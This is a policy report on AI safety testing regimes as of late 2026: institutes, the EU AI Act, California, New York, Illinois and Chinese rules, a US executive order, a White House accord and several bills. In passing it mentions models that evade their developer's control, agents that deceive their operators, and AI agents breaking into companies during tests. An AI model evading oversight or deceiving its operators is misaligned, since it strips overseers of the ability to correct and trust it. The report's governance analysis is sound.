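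In its 2023 founding document for the AI safety institute, the UK government noted that competition law and intellectual property limit what companies can tell one another, and suggested that the institute act as a trusted intermediary. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further in 2024 and proposed joint product tests.

British regulators could use the help. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them. A hospital regulator and a bank regulator might therefore find the same fault in the same model and never learn of each other's work.

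Advising regulators would take up staff time, and their questions would often be about ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. A hospital wants to know about missed heart attacks, but the institute recruited experts in pathogens and computer networks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff. A small liaison team, funded by the regulators that use it, would be a sensible start. It could answer questions about the model and leave the regulators to judge the product.

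These jobs need not all go to the same body. On present evidence, an institute's own testers are best used on a small number of frontier models and on harms that involve state secrets. For everything else, the institute would probably achieve more by writing test methods and sharing what it knows.

### Candour and enforcement

Testers rely on developers' staff for advice about a model, including which safeguards the team is worried about, and people talk less freely to someone who can fine their employer. A developer that expected a penalty might send lawyers to every meeting, answer only the exact questions testers asked, and stop offering them versions of its model that have no safeguards.

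This is the main practical argument for keeping an institute separate from the regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, has proposed versions of that separation. In June 2023, before the British institute existed, it called for a national laboratory named Sentinel. *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work* quotes the plan, under which Sentinel would loosely resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory, and aim to become the "brain" of an international AI regulator. It would begin by ensuring good practice at the leading companies and was meant to form the international regulatory function within five years, so the plan separated the laboratory from the regulator only loosely.

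The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended that the UK's existing AI safety institute become an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, but not a regulator. The institute would improve the science of evaluation, promote international standards and support outside assessments of models and developers.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on advanced AI, has proposed turning the British institute into an independent regulator with authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. It has proposed the same for the American institute, which it would move out of the Commerce Department. One advantage is that the people who understood a test would also decide how to respond to the results. If testing and regulation were split between two bodies, the regulator might misread a technical report or wait months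 for its own review while the model was on sale.

Voluntary cooperation can also make testers less candid, because an institute that has to ask for access has the same reason as a private evaluator to go easy on the company. The British institute has a research partnership with Google DeepMind, whose models it tests. That doesn't show that it has softened any finding, but a legal right to access would remove one source of pressure to do so.

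A legislature could give an AI safety institute the power to demand access to AI systems without the power to punish developers. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, has similar powers. It can subpoena evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and its conclusions about the cause of a crash cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration, a separate agency, makes and enforces the rules. Similarly, an institute could require a developer to hand over for testing a version of its system without safeguards, and a regulator would decide whether the results justified a penalty.

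Crash investigators usually arrive after the harm has happened, but an institute testing an AI system may discover a serious danger a week before release. It would then have to tell the regulator at once, and developers would know that. The institute therefore could not keep its most important findings completely confidential, although it could still keep minor faults and engineers' informal remarks to itself.

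One body can both advise companies and regulate them. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, advises companies on how to design their drug trials and later decides whether to approve the drugs. Companies cooperate because they can't sell the drugs otherwise. An AI regulator with that much power would depend less on developers' goodwill. The worst arrangement is probably an institute without that power that takes on a few weak enforcement duties, because it could lose developers' trust and gain little in return.

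### The dispute of September 2026

The British institute's reliance on goodwill became a problem in September 2026, mainly because of the White House rather than the developers. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

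Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1. It said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The request was not a published order, and neither company publicly challenged it. Anthropic had reason to take a request seriously, because earlier in the year the government had blocked it from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

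The White House had a defensible motive. A model that can find unknown flaws in common software endangers everyone who uses that software, and a government will want to repair its own systems before more people get access to the model. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, and delaying British testers leaves Britain with less time to prepare. The delay protects American systems only if those testers are a likely source of leaks.

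On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) presented the news as a sign of a softer American attitude to international work on AI safety. The British government confirmed the next day that testing before release would continue. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. The institute's quickest set of tests takes one to two weeks, so a delay that long could use up all the time available before a release.

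Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, according to The Next Web's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". At the end of November, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

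### Countries that depend on foreign developers

Britain lost access even though it has the best-funded testing institute in the world and a close alliance with the United States. A country with a smaller institute and less influence in Washington should expect a weaker position. Schwab and colleagues write that such countries have to govern models built elsewhere by companies they can't license or tax.

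A national law requiring access would help little if a foreign government forbade the company to comply. The country could then ban the model, but its hospitals and businesses would lose a useful product, and the danger from attackers abroad would remain.

Other measures need no foreign consent. Any institute can test a model through its public interface once it is on sale, and can examine an open-weight model in depth after release. Sector regulators can refuse products that lack evidence about the underlying model, and governments can write testing conditions into their own contracts. These measures all come later than a pre-release test, and none can recall an open-weight model people have already downloaded. But they give a country some control over how its own institutions use AI. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers such control the most achievable goal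 for governments in this position.

Smaller countries may also benefit from rules that larger markets impose, though Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how much. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full safety documents only to European customers, so nobody else learns much. But changing the model itself separately for each market is expensive, so if European rules lead a developer to train a safer model, customers in Kenya or Chile will probably get it too.

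Sharing between institutes offers more, as long as the testing institute has access to the models. Burnham said on 30 November that he was opening up the British institute's expertise to other countries. Britain can share its methods, software and tests of released models on its own authority. For unreleased American models, it would need the developers' cooperation and, after September, probably Washington's.

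## What testing does the law already require?

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act and China's rules on generative AI are the two major sets of rules that require companies to test general-purpose models or the services built on them. California requires the largest developers to publish and follow a testing policy, but lets them choose the tests. New York will do much the same from January 2027, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. US federal law doesn't require a safety test before a model's release, although the White House has obtained several promises from developers. Britain also relies on voluntary cooperation.

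| Rules | Who is covered | What must be tested | Who tests | What is published | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Systemic risks, including by attacking the model | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code of practice | Summaries where needed, under the code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
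| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | Developer | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | As in California | Developer | Safety framework | January 2027 |
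| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No fixed test, but a yearly audit | Independent auditor | Safety framework | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Training data and answers, mainly for forbidden content | Provider or a firm it hires, then the regulator | Official list of registered services | August 2023 |
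| US Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Federal agencies | Nothing, since the benchmark is classified | Framework finished in August 2026 |

The penalties differ even more than the duties. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €40 billion in revenue could owe €1.2 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most about 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the state's main duties. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Chinese authorities can suspend a service, which may cost a company more than any of the American fines.

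### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it. They may argue that a model is less dangerous than the amount of computation used to train it suggests.

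The developer must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, attack it to find weaknesses, and document the work. It must also reduce the systemic risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply to open models too. But the Act doesn't name particular tests or set a pass mark, and the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model.

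The code of practice supplies most of the missing detail, and a developer that doesn't sign it must show that it meets the same legal duties in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral were among the companies that signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code requires a developer to have qualified independent evaluators test each new model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed. The developer may also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early enough and found nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days would count as such a search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

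That second exception could become common in biology, where few evaluators have the necessary skills and outside testing is especially valuable. A developer might also fail to find an evaluator because it offered too little money or access. The AI Office could prevent this by asking what terms the developer had offered, or by keeping its own list of available evaluators.

A company that builds on someone else's model usually has none of these duties. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat it as the developer of a new model only if its further training uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The small company with the hospital triage assistant, which rents a model and writes instructions for it, would be far below that threshold. Its product falls under the separate rules for high-risk systems, most of which don't apply until 2027 or 2028.

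The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them with fines until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can therefore check a developer's results without relying on the evaluator the developer chose.

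### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to thousands of people would probably fall outside the definition, even if the total harm were large.

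A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it checks whether a model has reached one, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify which tests to run, so a developer must run a particular test only if it has promised to.

Holding developers to their own promises gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. A company that commits to five difficult tests can break the law by skipping one, but it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to "assess relevant capabilities." The law somewhat discourages developers from weakening their frameworks, because a developer that makes an important change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

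Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. A large developer's report has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact. The disclosure helps customers and journalists compare developers, but it doesn't ensure that anyone independent tests the model.

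Unlike most testing proposals, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research has warned that tests before release miss this period of internal use. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. However, the developers write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are confidential.

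The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. This protection could be valuable. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks.

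The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The main differences are a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, higher fines for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services where large developers must register. A developer that already complies in California should therefore need few new tests for New York.

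Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits are required from 2028. An audit could catch a company that never ran a test it had promised, but it will do less about a company whose framework promises very little. Without an audit, California and New York would learn of a skipped test mainly from whistleblowers or the company's own reports.

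The states passed laws on frontier testing because Congress had not. Duball notes that state legislatures have kept regulating AI despite attempts in Congress to override them. If one of those attempts succeeds, the United States could lose its only laws on frontier testing before Illinois carries out its first audit.

### China's assessment before launch

China has the most specific test of any major jurisdiction. Since 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion or mobilise people has had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most public chatbots, but not models that a company uses only internally or offers only to customers abroad.

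A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets the pass marks, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer.

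The limit on refusals is sensible, and Western safety rules lack one. Without it, a company could pass with a model that refused nearly everything. The assessors also sample the training data, so a company can fail because of that data even if the model's answers look acceptable.

The company may assess itself or hire another firm. It then submits the results to the provincial regulator, which runs its own tests before the national regulator decides. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered. A company that builds its product on a registered model can usually use a simpler local procedure, so regulators don't have to examine the same model repeatedly.

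China's assessment is the clearest example of a compulsory test before launch, but it is poor evidence that such a test can prevent catastrophes. It looks mainly for political content that the government forbids, discrimination, breaches of privacy and similar problems. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable for ordinary bad answers, but it would be useless for instructions on making a pathogen. The assessment also applies to services in China, so it does little to control how people abroad use Chinese models they have downloaded, such as Kimi K3.

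### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government chose a voluntary review. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives its text. The order told agencies to design, within 60 days, a procedure with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
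2. Agencies assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it crosses the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer together choose the partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

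The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still follow the framework. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, not the public. A model might therefore reach selected companies a month after the government first sees it and go on general sale much later, which would leave time to fix some of the software flaws it had found.

The order gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The standards body that houses CAISI takes part only through the Commerce Department, as one of several offices consulted. This arrangement suits a test that depends on classified knowledge of hacking. But a model that was mediocre at hacking and unusually helpful with biological weapons would not count as a covered frontier model.

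The order sets no consequence for a bad result, and Section 3(c) rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or clearance before release. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if reviewers had too little time to find the risks. It also pointed out that the order provided no new money, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would create a target for attackers.

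Within days, the government used other means to require Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* connects the dispute to export controls, which regulate the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Such powers can stop a model's distribution, but they don't specify in advance which tests developers should run or what results would be acceptable.

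### From the August framework to the White House accord

A White House official said that agencies had finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August and that talks about next steps were under way. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, stressed that participation was still voluntary for developers. By then AI agents had broken into real companies during tests, which strengthened the case for government involvement, but the legal position had not changed.

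The next measure was broader but no more binding. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text asks developers for four layers of control:

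- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more harms than the June order, and it applies to models during training. But the outside auditor assesses the company's controls and may not test the model itself. None of the four layers includes publishing the auditor's findings. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop general-purpose models, did not sign the accord.

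Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments more precisely as "voluntary on behalf of the industry" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start.

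In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to lead the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and model control and accountability (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

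Meanwhile the White House built closer ties with the government's testers at CAISI. CAISI's name now also refers to super intelligence, and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. No statute protects CAISI's independence. If the same office both sees the results early and negotiates with the companies, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a delay or a release was based on the evidence or the negotiation.

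### The legal force of the 31 December deadline

On 3 December the SI Force met the signatories, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that describes an agreement, though the headline suggests a government order. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

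The deadline has no legal force of its own. The pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), and there is no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report a year later, and still have kept its promise.

The order of the dates is also awkward. Companies have to hire auditors a month before the due date for the standards the auditors will presumably apply. The board committee that reviews compliance is supposed to meet by 31 January as well, so it may have no audit findings to discuss, and the companies have promised only to "aim" for that meeting. Hiring auditors early does let them comment on the standards, though it makes them somewhat less independent.

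Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before an audit begins and to state which safeguards they left out. The companies could accept those conditions in their contracts without waiting for a law.

Voluntary promises can still have some legal and practical effect. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face legal action for deceiving its customers or investors. After what happened to Anthropic in June, developers also have reason to fear displeasing the government. But that pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, whereas a statute would bind both companies and officials.

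### Twenty countries without a frontier developer

Most other governments also leave testing to the companies. In their August 2026 survey of 20 middle-power jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues recorded 136 provisions on AI. Of these, 90 provide for self-assessment, and only 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

These figures show that a government wanting outsiders to test a frontier model could use little of the existing law. Outside the EU, it would need both a new duty to test and a rule about who does the testing. The figures don't account for how many AI systems each provision covers, or for the fact that one strict law can have more effect than many guidelines.

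### What is known about compliance

The best systematic evidence concerns an earlier set of voluntary promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made in 2023, based on their public disclosures. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model.

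A zero doesn't prove that a company had no protection, because it may have had good security without disclosing it. Either way, outsiders can't rely on a promise they can't check. The new accord has the same weakness unless the companies publish their auditors' names and the scope and findings of the audits.

Binding laws have a shorter record. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its own framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows that making companies' own frameworks enforceable is difficult in practice, because a company can write an unclear promise and then interpret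 it in its own favor.

In Europe, the public will find it hard to judge whether developers comply, because developers need to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. China's list of registered services shows that companies went through the procedure, but it doesn't include their scores or the number of applicants that failed.

Lawsuits may produce better evidence than any of these disclosures. Duball reports that a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in relies on a California law against unauthorised access to computers. Such a lawsuit comes after the damage and doesn't require anyone to test the next model. But if it reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, including those showing what the company tested, who raised concerns, and how managers responded.

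## Should a failed test stop a release, and who would decide?

No US law specifies what must happen when a frontier model fails a safety test. By early December 2026 there were several American proposals: a plan from OpenAI, a framework from Anthropic, three bills in Congress and a set of principles from Senator Cantwell. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a British proposal in 2024. These proposals differ on what starts a review, who tests the model, who decides how to respond to a bad result, and what that decision-maker can do.

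| Design | What triggers action | Who tests | Who decides | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan | Planned public release of a highly capable model | CAISI | The developer | Published findings and recommendations |
| Anthropic's framework | One of four listed violations | Independent evaluator, perhaps later a government body | A government agency, possibly only through a court | Fines, a ban on further releases, limits on models already in use |
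| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Private body with a federal licence | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | Suspension for 45 or 90 days |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Planned internal or external use | Government evaluators inside the company | Secretary of Commerce | Blocked release, emergency halt, civil penalties |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release | Private verification bodies | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No approval, so no release |
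| Cantwell's framework | Continuous testing against federal standards | Government and outside groups | Not settled | Not settled, possibly civil or criminal penalties |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Planned release | AI safety institute and sector regulators | The same bodies | Refusal of approval |

### OpenAI and Anthropic: advice or enforcement

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would examine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, then recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision and publish both the findings and its response. A company that ignored a bad result would therefore face bad publicity more than punishment. The plan would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, which would give developers a reason to cooperate. But as OpenAI words it, the ban depends on whether an evaluation took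 place, so a model that did badly could apparently still qualify for federal use.

The plan's other sanction is liability, under which a developer could have to pay for severe harm that its model causes. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the other duties depend on liability for their consequences, and objects that OpenAI states it only as a single principle. Liability is also weakest against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth.

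Anthropic wants some way to "block or deter" the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and gives policymakers a range of options. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- the developer had not completed and published the required reports and evaluations;
- the independent evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly;
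- the developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent the agency from abusing these powers, a legislature could make it go to court each time it wanted to use one. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary measure that would lapse unless a court upheld it.

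Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. That would stop officials from punishing a company on a hunch or for political reasons, but it would also mean the agency could not act if its scientists thought a model was dangerous and the evaluator disagreed. The evaluator would in effect decide, and the developer would normally have chosen the evaluator. The rules on evaluators' independence therefore matter more in this design than in one where officials do the testing.

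Much of the enforcement would come after release, because developers would publish test results when they released a model and a broader risk report every six months. An agency that relied on these documents would often learn of a danger after people had started using the model. A ban on further releases would then mainly pressure the developer to fix the model already in use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that tests have little value unless an authority can refuse approval. Pollution audits in Gujarat give this some support, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest, which had the most reason to fear closure. However, the Gujarat regulator could measure the pollution it was punishing, while an AI regulator would usually have to act on a prediction of harm.

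### The bills in Congress

An early draft of the FRONTIER Act relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto, according to *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the version that reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That version included a power to stop models through emergency orders, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes.

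The July bill would apply its strictest rules to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal licence. If that body decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. The Secretary would need a new finding to renew the 90-day order.

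Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

A failed test might not be enough to trigger any of this. The risk has to be "present or impending", and a test that shows a model can help an amateur make a pathogen doesn't show that anybody is about to try. The private body would also judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it seems the Secretary could not suspend a model merely for falling short of that benchmark. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines the private body's assessment as a review of matters such as the developer's framework, governance and risk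 monitoring, which is closer to an audit than to a test of the model.

A developer below the top tier would not need a verification body. If it trained a dangerous model, the Secretary would depend on the developer's own reports or on a whistleblower. The bill also gives little detail about the officials who would run the system. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the under secretary who must license the private bodies and write the minimum rules for developers.

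Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version still relies on private verification and still lets the government block dangerous models, but contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on frontier audits and incident reports, but the revision and the two other bills leave stronger state laws in place. That is a large change from September, when Stan reported that a draft by Senate negotiators would override state AI laws.

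The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline on 19 November. The outline included civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The draft bill, which followed in early December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards, and would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

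Hashim and colleagues call it the strongest of the three bills but criticise its timetable. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If models kept improving at the pace METR measured in November, doubling the length of task they can complete every 3.6 months, that length would grow 32-fold in that time. The Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, so for more than a year the government could stop a model without having the evaluators and standards that should inform the decision.

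Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system, in which the regulator would have to approve every advanced model before it went on sale. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before they reached the market.

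Cantwell's framework is more specific about standards than about enforcement. NIST would write the standards, and models with dangerous abilities would get closer review. A committee aide told Roll Call that officials with national security expertise might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside evaluators might test whether agents deceive their operators. The aide said that enforcement would be worked out in negotiations. The lack of detail on enforcement could soon matter, because Democrats take control of Congress in January and Cantwell may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

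### Approval on the model of medicines

Drug regulation is the usual example of a failed test keeping a product off the market. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine whether the same approach would suit AI. They define approval regulation as a minimum set of experiments combined with a government licence that depends on the results. They think copying the drug system without changes would suit frontier AI badly.

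Drug approval works well because regulators can measure the risk and watch the product develop. An American company must apply to the FDA before it first gives a new drug to people, and the agency can halt a trial that looks unsafe. By the time the company asks for approval, hundreds or thousands of patients have usually taken the drug at known doses, so reviewers can count how many suffered liver damage and compare that with the figure for patients who took something else. The licence then covers a fixed chemical for stated uses.

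Frontier AI lacks most of these advantages. Nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes, so testers have only proxy tasks. Carpenter and Ezell call the uncertainty about harms deep, meaning regulators can't assign reliable probabilities to them. The product is also hard to define, because the same model behaves differently with new instructions, tools or further training. Several companies may have contributed to the version that causes harm. Development is harder to observe too, because a company can train a model and use it internally for months before any regulator knows it exists.

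Harm from an AI model may also spread far beyond its user. A dangerous drug mainly injures the patients who take it, so a regulator can limit the damage by warning doctors. If someone uses a model to make a pathogen, the victims may be people who have never used the model.

Because tests leave so much uncertain, the decision would often depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose testers can't tell whether a model would help with a new kind of cyberattack. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait because it could not show that the model met the standard, but under the FRONTIER Act, the model would stay on sale because the Secretary could not show an imminent risk.

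One good reply from supporters of approval is that testing methods can improve after a law requires them. Congress first required evidence of a drug's safety before sale in 1938, ten years before British researchers published the first modern randomised drug trial. But medicine regulators learned partly from patients whom bad drugs had harmed, and learning from accidents is much less acceptable if one accident could kill thousands of people.

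Regulators can also make AI development easier to observe. Evaluators inside a company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would know about a model long before its release. Carpenter and Ezell expect governments to learn from lighter regulation and better tests, which might make approval workable later.

A legislature could also block a release only if testers had verified a dangerous capability and bypassed the safeguards around it, without requiring proof of safety. Today's tests can support that decision because it depends on something the model did, not on a failure to find danger. The rule would miss dangers that nobody found, so it would protect the public less than a perfect licensing system. But no such system is available, and the narrower rule would keep fewer harmless models off the market than requiring proof of safety.

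### How the US government stopped a model in June 2026

The United States has already stopped a frontier model without a law on safety testing. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A company that sells to the public can't easily check every user's nationality, so a rule like that can come close to a general ban.

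The episode showed that officials already had the power to block an AI company's release, but no public standard for using it, including what a company must change to get a restriction lifted. This weakens the common objection that a formal power to block would give the government a control over AI companies that it now lacks.

Export controls are also a poor substitute for a safety rule, because they depend on who receives a technology. Under a ban on foreign users, an American criminal could still use a dangerous model while a hospital in Canada could not. Export controls are faster, though, and officials may not want to wait for an evaluator's report and a court hearing if a model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations.

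The dispute didn't end with a clear rule either. Anthropic later released newer models to the public, but in September it was still negotiating with the government over foreign access to Mythos 5.1. Outsiders can't tell whether the original suspension prevented any attacks, because nobody has published the evidence for it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have needed a stated reason, an expiry date and conditions for lifting it. Officials might still have avoided these limits by citing a different ground, such as foreign policy. As a related protection, Anthropic's framework would require an agency to treat equally capable models alike and bar it from favouring or penalising a developer for unrelated reasons.

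### A model that never leaves the company

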